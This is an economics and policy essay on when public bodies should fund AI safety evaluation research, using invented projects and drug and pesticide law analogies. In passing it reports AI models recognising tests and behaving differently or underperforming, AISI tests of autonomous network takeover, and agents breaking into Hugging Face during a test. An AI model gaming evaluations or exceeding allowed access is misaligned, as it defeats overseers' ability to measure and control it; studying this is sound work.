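# Public Funding Criteria for AI Safety Evaluation Research

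## What evaluation research is and who might pay for it

Before public bodies fund research, they ask whether firms would do the work without help, whether anyone could recover the cost by selling the results, and whether the benefits justify the expense. Research into testing AI models for danger is a recent candidate for such funding, and these criteria are awkward to apply to it. A few large developers control many of the most capable models, other models circulate freely online, and much of the benefit of a good test may go to people who don't know the test exists.

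An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. For example, one might test whether a model can write working malicious software (a capability) or whether it misleads its users when that would help it finish a task (a tendency). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluations" more broadly, as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. A maths exam for a chatbot meets that definition but not the narrower one, which is the one that matters to a funder of safety work.

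### A test of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced AI models, often before their launch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of one such test, which measures whether a model can take over a well-protected company network without human help.

AISI built a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three zones (corporate, management and research), and its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on the machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI did not plant a way in. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no login for it. Its only objective is to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password in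 the research zone, and the testers give it no hints about how to do so.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result reflects what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer could get from them. The network also had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A pass rate alone would not show any of this, and funders pay partly for the work of finding and reporting such flaws.

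### Research, services and infrastructure

Evaluation research produces new tests, datasets or methods for AI safety evaluation, as opposed to running an existing test for a client. Building the Zero Energy network, for example, was evaluation research. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

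This kind of work can become outdated quickly. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", an earlier and easier simulation of a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, AISI had built a series of harder networks, and models had solved the hardest one the first time AISI used it. A funder who pays for one test may therefore receive another application from the same applicants within the year.

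Some evaluation research examines whether existing tests measure what they are meant to, rather than producing new ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models can reach correct multiple-choice answers by shortcuts, which inflates their scores, and that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse on tests than in other settings. They also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers need a method to address this last problem, because more tests alone won't fix it.

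A testing service is a different purchase, in which the provider runs an existing test on a client's model and reports the results. A single run can cost little compared with developing the test. The median solve of Zero Energy, for example, cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. For a long run of "The Last Ones", AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cost of about $85 with two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from developers' advertised prices for using their models, so they exclude the cost of the specialists who set up a run and interpret the results.

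The results of a testing service usually stay with the client. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers typically work under custom, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes testing by developers and their contractors from testing by third parties, who can provide far more testers with more varied backgrounds.

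Many testers need shared infrastructure because few can afford their own. Computing power is the clearest example. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of "The Last Ones" with budgets of up to 100 million tokens each (a token is a fragment of text, and developers bill by the token). Anthropic's model was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget. A tester with a small budget can therefore miss a dangerous ability.

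Secure access is the other main item. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that most outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. Closer inspection could expose the developer's trade secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority in its own right, because good facilities and procedures would allow deeper scrutiny while protecting intellectual property. It also notes a gap between the facilities that are technically possible and those that exist.

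A single grant application can easily include half a year of work to build a test, a fee for running it on five models, and a budget for computing. It makes sense to price these parts separately, since clients may be willing to pay for the testing service but not for the published test.

### The possible payers

Developers are the obvious payers because they rely partly on evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and so need some evaluations regardless of what others do. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo to the US government, Kraprayoon (2025) argues that companies will fix failures that directly cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service. Companies also want security results that help them sell to regulated industries. Kraprayoon doubts that they will pay enough for costly basic research with little immediate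 commercial return, such as work on why models develop unexpected abilities.

Customers want something narrower. A hospital choosing an AI system needs to know whether the system is safe enough for its wards. Independent test reports can support that decision, a use the Singapore document also mentions, but the hospital has little reason to commission a new testing method. An insurer that covers losses from AI failures would want results that help it predict how often its clients will claim and for how much. A test could be excellent science and still be useless to the insurer if the policy doesn't cover the harm being tested.

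Charities can pay for work that has no buyer if it serves their stated purpose, and many will want the results published. But their budgets are limited, and their donors' priorities change.

Governments want evaluations partly for early warning of dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that was due to become freely downloadable within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the most recent leading models at hacking. AISI has also estimated that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on such tasks. That is roughly how long defenders have to prepare, and it is hard to think of a private client who would have commissioned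 the measurement.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the main test suites as a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and people who don't pay can't be excluded. The paper compares such suites to the work of national measurement laboratories and calls for laws to protect them from the interests of the companies being tested. The comparison is attractive but doesn't settle which tests should be funded or how much money they should get.

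A public body can also co-fund a project, paying part of the cost while firms, charities or other governments pay the rest. A firm's share need not be cash. In the consortium that Kraprayoon proposes, companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models, and would receive early access to the results, shared intellectual property rights and publicly funded researchers working on their problems. However, outside testers already depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, which *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies as a potential conflict of interest. A funder that requires a contribution from the company under test could make this dependence worse.

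### Open-weight models and registrants

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish the weights withhold the training code and data. Publication is irreversible because, although a hosting site can delete its copy, nobody can recall the copies that users have already made. Users can also remove the safeguards.

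Openness means testers don't need the developer to give them access, but they may still need legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identifies permission to test as the key challenge with a model such as Meta's Llama 3.3. It cites a March 2024 open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, that asked for a safe harbour for independent testers.

A registrant is a firm listed in an official register. AI has two kinds of register, one for firms that build models (developers) and one for firms that check them (auditors). Developers are possible buyers of tests and auditors are possible sellers, so "there are only four registrants" could mean that the market has hardly any customers or hardly any suppliers, depending on the register.

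The word "registrant" has an older use in pesticide law, where it means the firm that holds a product's approval. Sales of the product can repay what the firm spent on safety data. An AI register lists firms, and being listed need not bring a firm any income, so funding rules written for pesticides don't automatically suit AI.

Pesticides clearly illustrate one problem that funders look for. A product for a rarely grown crop may never sell enough to cover the cost of the studies required for its approval. This report calls that a "market limitation", and the market limitation test is whether expected sales are too small to repay the cost of the work. The phrase is descriptive, and agencies don't use a standard term. For example, the appraisal guidelines of Ireland's enterprise department, DETE, have a chapter on "Market Failure Analysis".

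### Three invented projects

Numbers make these definitions easier to judge, so the table gives figures for hypothetical projects. The figures are fixed so that every criterion can be applied to the same facts. "Worth" means the monetary value of the benefit a group would receive if the project went ahead.

| Illustrative project | What it produces | Cost | Expected sales | Worth to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
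| A | A published test suite for open-weight models | £2m | None | £1.2m to firms together; £4.8m to the public |
| B | A testing service sold to developers | £2m | £3m | £0.5m to people and firms other than the clients |
| C | A published method for detecting whether a model behaves differently when tested | £1m | None | £0.5m to each of three developers; £2.5m to the public |

Project A resembles the simulated networks that AISI builds, but its makers would give the tests free to anyone who wants to check a downloadable model. Project B runs existing tests for developers who pay for the results, and some of the benefit reaches people who are not its clients. Project C studies a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe, which is that models can recognise when they are being tested. Its researchers might, for example, give a model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare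 its behaviour. The method would benefit three separate developers, including any that had not helped to pay for it.

Official guidance gives a fair idea of what happens to proposals like these. In a worked example about a grant to an imaginary insulation company, the UK government has the ministry begin by checking that its objective addresses a market failure or a concern about fairness, and that a subsidy is the right tool. For research subsidies the UK government expects the assessment to use the same kinds of analysis and evidence as the authority's own business case for the spending, so one file of evidence often has to answer several questions. A funder asks four of them:

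1. Is there a market failure, so that firms and their customers, left to themselves, would produce too little of the work?
2. Is there a market limitation, with expected sales too small to repay the cost?
3. Is the grant additional, in the sense that some of the outcome would happen only because of it?
4. Is there a business case, which means that the proposal is needed, worth its cost, affordable and deliverable?

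## Market failure in evaluation research

An applicant who claims a market failure has to show that free exchange supplies less of the work than is efficient, not just that the work is useful and short of money. For evaluation research, the usual claim is that a test can be worth a great deal to everybody together but too little to any one firm to justify paying for it. Economists worked out the general argument decades before anyone tested AI models. It has three premises, and a funder can check each against a particular proposal.

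### Why firms stop short

Knowledge costs much less to copy than to produce. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the American economist Richard Nelson argued that a firm can seldom capture the full value of its basic research, because the results often turn out to be useful in industries where it sells nothing. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what information is worth before seeing it and have no need to pay once they have seen it. AISI's simulated company network is also much easier to copy than to build, since anyone who obtained the files could run it without repeating the months of work.

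The second premise concerns how much of a public good is efficient. Someone who buys a sandwich compares the price with their own enjoyment, since nobody else can eat it. Many people can use the same published test at once, so the right comparison adds up what it is worth to all of them. Paul Samuelson set out this condition in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). With benefits and costs in money, it reads:

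$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} MB_i(q) = MC(q)$$

Here $q$ is the amount of the good, $n$ is the number of people and firms who benefit, $MB_i(q)$ is what person or firm $i$ would gain from one more unit, and $MC(q)$ is what that unit would cost. (Samuelson's own version uses the rates at which people would give up private goods for more of the public one.)

Suppose a test suite has ten tasks, and an eleventh would cost £50,000 to write. Four developers would each gain £10,000 from it, and the public would gain £30,000. The total benefit is £70,000, so the eleventh task is worth writing. If a twelfth would cost the same but bring a total benefit of only £40,000, the suite should have only eleven tasks.

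The last premise is that a firm counts only its own benefit. Firm $j$ adds tasks until $MB_j(q) = MC(q)$, and it stops before the efficient point because its own gain is only one term of the sum. In the example, each developer compares a £10,000 benefit with a £50,000 cost and leaves the task unwritten. This can happen even if the firm values its reputation and its managers take satisfaction in doing good, because both are part of its own benefit. The firm leaves out value to other people that never comes back to it in any form.

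Samuelson also saw that his condition is hard to apply because people have a reason to misreport what a public good is worth to them. They will understate its value if they expect to be charged in proportion to their answer, and overstate it if someone else is paying. A funder that asks developers how much they would value a new testing method should expect similar misreporting, and real applications will never have benefit figures as clean as those of Projects A, B and C.

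### Published tests, secret tests and audits

How far the market failure argument applies depends on what the researchers plan to deliver. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Its makers can publish the tasks or keep them secret so that developers cannot train models on them. An audit is a check of one developer's model or practices, usually for a fee.

| Product | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep out non-payers? |
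|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | Not at first, but training on it wears it out | No |
| Secret test | Hardly, as long as the tasks stay secret | Yes |
| Paid audit | Yes, it takes up specialists' time | Yes |

The formal model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* complicates the paper's own description of test suites as a public good. It gives the power of task $j$ to tell better models from worse ones as

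$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the task's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the best models, and $\phi$ is a function that peaks when the two match. The last term, $z_j$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models already know the task or have tuned themselves to it. At $z_j = 0.5$ the task has lost half its power. A developer that trains on published tasks therefore spoils them for everyone else, which makes a published benchmark more like a shared pasture than a lighthouse.

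It also needs upkeep, and the paper argues that upkeep gets more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write tasks that the best models find hard. Its evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a commercial recruitment platform. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, people who did the hardest quarter of the tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than people who did the easiest quarter. The data support the claim that these experts are scarce, but they come from a single company and aren't evidence about whether anyone underinvests in tests.

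Keeping a test secret solves the problem of wear and lets the owner charge developers for each run. But it makes Arrow's difficulty worse. A buyer who inspects most kinds of information before paying gets them for free, and inspecting a secret test also ruins it. Clients therefore have to trust that the tasks are sound without reading them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes that owners disclose their procedures: who writes the tasks, how the owner checks for leaks, and when it retires old tasks.

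A paid audit is closest to an ordinary service. An auditor who spends a month with one developer can't spend it with another, and a developer who doesn't pay gets no audit. Only the published findings, if any, resemble a public good.

The researchers' decision to publish therefore often stops them from charging, and a funder can reasonably ask whether they need to publish. Project A can hardly avoid publishing, because its tests are meant for everyone.

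### The Green Book's five failures

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow for significant spending, lists five market failures, the first of which is the failure to provide public goods. Published benchmarks and published methods, such as the one in Project C, are obvious examples of public goods, although benchmarks can wear out with use.

An externality is an effect on someone other than the buyer and the seller. When a developer buys an audit and fixes what the auditor finds, people with no connection to either firm may be safer. A more fundamental externality arises in the market for AI models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system used to make intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm and the developer has too little reason to prevent it. The developer therefore also has too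 little reason to test whether its model can make such images. Private demand for tests thus depends partly on who is liable for the harm, and Bengio and colleagues report that it remains unclear whether existing liability law suits these cases. Clearer liability might raise demand for tests without any grant.

Market power arises when an industry has too few buyers or sellers. It is most visible in audits and other tests of closed models, where the developer both commissions the work and controls access to the model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. More research funding won't fix this on its own, because a tester with a large grant still needs the developer to grant access.

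Imperfect information affects audits and comparative test results. If customers can't tell a rigorous audit from an easy one, a rigorous auditor can't charge more for the extra work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that openness combined with outside verification could produce a "race to the top" among developers. That would happen only if buyers learned enough from the results to reward careful developers. The UK guidance also treats credit constraints as a problem of imperfect information, because lenders who can't judge a borrower lend too little. A young testing company might be unable to borrow its setup costs even if it had good prospective customers.

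The remaining market failure is co-ordination failure, where people who would all gain from acting together don't manage it. Acting together would typically produce shared methods and common standards. *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes companies that each build their own system of human review for AI they have bought, because they can't learn enough from public tests. They all solve much the same problem, but none of them contributes to a shared resource that others could use.

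A listed market failure doesn't oblige a government to pay. Under the same guidance, public action is "not always necessary or desirable", and officials must explain why businesses, households and charities can't achieve the result themselves. Officials can also argue for funding on grounds of fairness between groups or places, without showing a market failure.

### Projects A, B and C

Project A costs £2m and is worth £6m in total: £1.2m to firms and £4.8m to the public. Even if every firm that benefited joined a single fund and paid in the full value of its benefit, the fund would be £0.8m short. The failure is one of public goods, and no amount of negotiation among the firms would remove it. (The UK guidance counts value to UK residents, so a British funder would have to ask how much of the £4.8m stays in the country.)

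Project C also yields a published result, but it can fail for a different reason. The method costs £1m and is worth £500,000 to each of three developers, so none of them would pay for it alone. Their combined benefit is £1.5m, and if they split the cost equally, each would pay about £333,000 and be about £167,000 better off. If one developer refused to join, the other two would each have to pay £500,000 for something worth £500,000 to them, and might or might not go ahead. If they did, the developer that refused would get the full £500,000 benefit for nothing. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and the project can fail even though all three want it.

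A public body might solve this cheaply by getting the developers to agree, without paying for the research. Their agreement could still fall short of the efficient result, because the developers would not count the £2.5m benefit to the public when they bargain. They might settle on a cheaper version of the method, or one they keep to themselves.

The testing service, Project B, costs £2m and earns £3m. Other people gain a further £0.5m. This is an externality, but it doesn't change the decision to run the service, because the provider makes a £1m profit without it. So B has no clear market failure. An applicant could still argue that the service would test too few models, or that no bank would lend the £2m. Either might be true, but each needs its own evidence beyond the £0.5m externality.

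*The Benchmark Ceiling* represents the gap between private and social value with a fraction, $\alpha$, the share of a benchmark's value that its producer can capture. The socially optimal investment $I$ maximises $V(B) - C(I)$, where $V(B)$ is the value of a benchmark of validity $B$ and $C(I)$ is the cost. The producer maximises $\alpha V(B) - C(I)$, so it invests less whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. The firms' combined share is 0.2 in Project A, and a single developer's share is 0.125 in Project C. In Project B the provider's share is at most about 0.86, because the clients value the service at no less than the £3m they pay.

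All three fractions are below 1, yet one of the projects goes ahead without help. An all-or-nothing project goes ahead if the captured value covers its cost, which depends only partly on $\alpha$. The paper also assumes that $\alpha$ is below 1 and lists its actual size as an open question. Its conclusion that private producers underinvest therefore follows from the model, and the size of the shortfall is unknown.

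### What developers already pay for

The argument so far would be misleading if developers had strong reasons of their own to pay for evaluation research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines those reasons and classifies by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine were about safety evaluations, compared with 31 about making better use of human feedback in training. The count leaves out unpublished work, which could be considerable, and assigns each paper to only one topic.

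Delaney and colleagues also looked at three incentives, because publications give only a partial view. A developer that can show credible test results looks safer to customers and recruits, but a failed test can damage its reputation. Developers also need tests that satisfy regulators, and may prefer to design these tests themselves. Finally, testers often have to improve a model's performance on a task to find out what it can do, so a developer can learn from the work how to build a more useful product. Delaney and colleagues did not include safety evaluations among the three fields they expected companies to keep neglecting.

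They still thought that governments and charities should fund the work, because developers gain from tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Hiring outside testers only partly solves this problem, since developers may prefer those who write easier tests. More recently, *Frontier AI Auditing* identified the same misaligned incentives in developers' internal evaluations, along with developers' limited ability to foresee how their systems could cause harm outside the company. If these arguments are right, private funding can produce many tests but too few that the public can trust.

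Some of this 2024 account is out of date. Delaney and colleagues pointed to a US presidential order that required companies to share test results with the government. That order has since been revoked, and in September 2026 the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord on outside auditors. The reputational incentive now looks stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Afterward, developers that had given outside testers only a marginal role began competing to promise them access.

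Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years and already run a joint business group. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. He welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

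Developers do pay for evaluations, but mostly to test their own models, which is closer to Project B than to A or C. They have funded less shared research, as the theory predicts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with charities in late 2023. The fund has had a little over $10 million and received more than 100 proposals for its latest round of grants, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. That sum can't fairly be compared with the $1 billion pledge, which covers every kind of safety work and has no published breakdown.

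The new spending also revives the worry about who chooses the tester. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that calls for evaluators who have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the first condition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. The non-profit groups in its planned pilots would use their own money, which protects their independence but leaves open where that money comes from. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety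 gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

Bengio and colleagues think competition between developers might make matters worse. A firm that delays a launch for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival, and there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures hold up over time. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gets a more mixed result from a mathematical model in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots, and an agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The agencies therefore tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The supplier's improvements help every agency at once, but it may invest too little because the fees it negotiates don't give it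 the full value of those improvements.

The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It also treats safety investment as extra training data, so applying it to testing is an extrapolation. Still, it is a reasonable starting point for funders. Private buyers are more likely to pay for work on a single company's product than for work on a general-purpose AI model that many products use.

None of this evidence measures how much evaluation research society should have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts and calls for more public and private funding. That may well be right, but the comparison can't establish a market failure. Car makers spend more on engines than on crash tests, but that alone doesn't show whether they run too few crash tests.

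### Whether the state would do better

Almost any business has a market failure on the Green Book's list. The smell of a village bakery, for example, pleases people who buy nothing, its customers can't inspect the kitchen, and the next bakery may be ten miles away. People who identify a market failure usually go on to compare the imperfect market with an ideal government. The economist Harold Demsetz objected to this comparison in *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969), a direct criticism of Arrow. He called it the "nirvana" approach and argued that the only useful comparison is between institutions that could really exist.

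Part of the answer to Demsetz's objection is to count a market failure only if it changes what happens, which rules out Project B. The rest of the objection stands and applies to Project A. A state-run version might cost £4m, and its tasks might go out of date so quickly that the benefits halved to £3m. It would then be better to have no test suite. If the state only overspent by half, the suite would still bring £6m of benefit for £3m. Identifying a market failure doesn't show which of these outcomes is more likely, so a funder has to judge that separately.

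Public money can also distort the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that a firm gains more from influencing a benchmark as the stakes attached to the scores rise, and that it could do so without falsifying anything, by lobbying over which tasks are included. Official endorsement raises those stakes. The legal protection the paper proposes would help only if the government maintained it.

There is some evidence that state testers can do useful work. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. The kind of comparison Demsetz wanted would also require knowing what private testers would have found for the same money, and nobody has run that experiment.

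Demsetz's approach also suggests private remedies. An owner who keeps a test secret and sells access to it turns something like a public good into a product, without a grant. Fewer people can then check the test or use it. This arrangement could still be better for tests of dangerous capabilities, where publishing the tasks might help an attacker.

### Shaping a market

*The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), by the University College London economist Mariana Mazzucato, argues that governments made many of the early, risky investments behind technologies such as the internet and GPS, and that they create and shape markets as well as repair them. On this view, a government that waits for proof of market failure would invest too late and with too little ambition.

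The market for AI audits fits her account quite well. Much of the demand comes from what governments require or encourage, as with the EU's AI Act and the White House accord. A government that wanted a strong profession of independent testers might support Project B even though B can cover its own costs.

A, B and C would all help to shape a market somehow, so the idea of market shaping doesn't help a funder choose between them. UK guidance treats such ambitions as transformational change, meaning radical and permanent change, which single projects rarely bring about. Ministers set the aim for a whole programme, and each project then has to show what it adds. Officials who expect a transformation must state their assumptions openly and support them with evidence. For a programme to build up independent testers, they would have to say how many the country should have, what the testers should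 be able to do, and when public support would end. Without such details, officials could cite market shaping to justify paying a profitable firm indefinitely.

### National security

Some people would fund tests of weapons-related or hacking abilities without first requiring evidence of a market failure. They see this testing as part of defence, which is the state's job, and governments don't have to show that private firms would supply too few soldiers before funding an army.

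Economists agree with some of this, since the UK guidance gives national security as a standard example of a public good. The public good is the protection itself, and a test is one input to it. A secret government test of a foreign model can therefore contribute to everyone's security even though hardly anyone may see the result. Some of this work also needs things that only a state can easily provide. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that federal research can offer neutrality, continuity and access to classified information, and that evaluation frameworks have uncertain commercial payoffs. It lists a lack of commercial incentives as one of several reasons for federal funding, along with informing the government's own policy.

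A ministry that commissions a test to warn its own network defenders is buying information for its own use. It doesn't need a market failure to justify that, just as a hospital doesn't need one to buy thermometers. If the ministry instead pays a university to publish a test suite for everyone, it is giving a subsidy, so it matters whether others would have paid. Even a purchase for the ministry's own use has to be good value compared with the alternatives, including any test that a private firm already sells.

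The security argument is also easy to stretch. A model that can write software can usually help with an attack, so nearly any test of it has some bearing on security. An official could easily describe Project B as relevant to security, even though its clients would be willing to pay £3m for it.

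## The market limitation test

The market limitation test is narrower than a test for market failure, because it concerns only whether a product's expected sales would repay its cost. The costs come first and the sales later, so the test discounts the sales, which means converting future money into its value today. There is a market limitation if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_t-K_t}{(1+r)^t}<C_0$$

Here $C_0$ is the cost of developing the product, $R_t$ is its sales in year $t$, $K_t$ is the cost of making and delivering it in that year, $r$ is the discount rate and $T$ is the number of years counted. At a 7% discount rate, £107 received next year counts as £100 today.

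A market can work efficiently even when it is too small to repay the cost of developing a product. Suppose a test for an obscure chatbot would cost £500,000 to develop, its few customers would pay £100,000 in total, and nobody else would benefit. Nobody will develop the test, which is the right outcome because it would cost more than it is worth. A large market can still fail. Audits of leading models might bring in hundreds of millions of pounds a year, easily covering their cost, but many could be poor because customers can't judge their quality.

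The test appeals to officials because sales and costs are easier to estimate than a product's value to everyone it affects. But a limited market doesn't show that the product is worth having. That has to be established separately, and the older laws that use the test do so in different ways.

### Counting patients and acres

Congress wrote the test into U.S. drug law in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. An "orphan" drug treats a disease so rare that companies tend to neglect it. In its findings, Congress reasoned that a company developing such a drug can expect small sales relative to the cost of development (U.S. Code, 2010).

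Under the U.S. Code, a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A drug for a more common disease can still qualify if there is "no reasonable expectation" that U.S. sales will recover the cost of developing the drug and supplying it there. This sales test is older than the patient count, which Congress added in 1984, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code's *Protection for drugs for rare diseases or conditions*. Patients are easier to count than future sales are to predict, and a company that relies on the count doesn't have to defend a forecast.

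Pesticide law has a similar pair of routes. A manufacturer must submit safety studies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each use of a pesticide, and the studies cost much the same whether the crop is wheat or radishes. EPA's *Minor Uses and Grower Resources* gives the definition of a "minor use", which covers crops grown on fewer than 300,000 acres in the United States. Other uses qualify if they don't give the registrant "sufficient economic incentive" and also meet one of four conditions:

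- There are too few effective alternatives.
- The alternatives are riskier for people or the environment.
- The pesticide will play a significant part in managing pests' resistance to other products.
- It will play a significant part in integrated pest management, which combines chemicals with other methods of control.

| | Rare diseases | Minor pesticide uses |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Fewer than 200,000 people affected | Crop grown on fewer than 300,000 acres |
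| Sales | No reasonable expectation of recovering the cost | Insufficient economic incentive |
| Further condition on the sales route | None | At least one of the four above |
| Main reward | Seven years without the same drug from a competitor, and a tax credit | Exclusive use of the safety data for a set period |

The four conditions deal with the obscure chatbot problem. Without them, the maker of a pesticide that nobody needs could claim the reward, because that pesticide would also sell poorly. The definition of an orphan drug has no equivalent condition, although a company must still show that its drug works before selling it.

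Counts of patients and acres ignore prices. A disease with 20,000 patients can support a $4 billion market if each patient's treatment costs $200,000 a year. An acre of strawberries counts the same as an acre of buckwheat, although growers will usually pay much more to protect the strawberries. A count of AI developers would also be a poor guide to the demand for tests, because three large developers could easily pay more for them than 300 small ones.

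### Forecasting the sales of a mosquito spray

EPA took a long time to find a workable method for the sales route. Under guidance from 1997, a use qualified if registering it cost more than one year of gross sales. According to a summary by the American law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA was concerned that gross sales overstate a firm's return, and that one year of sales understates the return on a product that will sell for ten. EPA's *Defining "Economic Minor Use" Under FIFRA 2(ll)(2)* (2014), prepared for a meeting in May 2012, says that EPA had made only one such determination by then, for a non-profit organisation. It proposes treating registration as an investment but leaves open how low a return must be to count as "insufficient", since firms are used to different returns.

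The most useful example is *Minor Use Determination of Deltamethrin as a Mosquito Adulticide under FIFRA 2(ll)(2)*, a memo by two EPA officials (Mallampalli and Berwald, 2016). The manufacturer, Bayer, wanted to sell deltamethrin, an existing insecticide, for spraying from trucks to kill adult mosquitoes. If this was a minor use, Bayer would get ten years in which competitors couldn't rely on its studies to register their own products.

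Mallampalli and Berwald put the cost of registration at $1.274 million. They assumed that Bayer would charge $0.43 per acre and, from the third year, treat about 2.1 million acres a year, for annual sales of $907,000. They also assumed that 35% of this would remain after production and marketing, or about $317,000 a year. At a discount rate of 7%, the results were:

| Years counted | Value today of net sales | Less cost of registration |
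|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.011m | –$0.263m |
| 10 | $1.939m | +$0.665m |

The spray therefore loses money over five years but returns 20% a year over ten. Mallampalli and Berwald decided that it qualified because investments in registration are risky and can't be undone, and a small product has to compete for money inside a large company. They acknowledged that they could be wrong.

The price matters even more than the number of years. The Bayer mosquito spray that deltamethrin was to replace had sold for $1.43 to $2.85 per acre. At $1.43, with the same sales volume and margin, five years of net sales would be worth about $3.4 million, well above the cost. With the memo's other assumptions, Bayer would break even over five years at a price of about $0.54. The memo's break-even price of about $0.41 can't be right, since the assumed price of $0.43 already produces a loss.

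The public benefit condition constrained the decision more than the forecast did. Mallampalli and Berwald examined three of the four possible benefits. They rejected two because other sprays killed mosquitoes about as well and similar chemicals were already available for managing resistance. They accepted only that deltamethrin would help integrated pest management, partly because it does little harm to other insects.

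In 2018, EPA formally replaced the 1997 rule. According to EPA's *Pesticides; Guidance for Pesticide Registrants on the Determination of Minor Use* (2018), the new method accounts for the delay between costs and sales, several years of revenue, and the cost of making and distributing the product. The guidance isn't binding, and EPA can depart from it.

An applicant who counts ten years of sales for an AI test is almost certainly overstating them. Models solved AISI's hardest simulated network the first time AISI used it, so a commercial test of that kind might have a year or two to earn back its cost. But an applicant can also make a sound business look hopeless by counting only the first year, when customers are still deciding whether to buy.

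### Remdesivir and the date of the count

Medicines law also requires officials to judge a market as of the date of the company's request. This works well enough for a disease such as muscular dystrophy, where the number of patients changes slowly.

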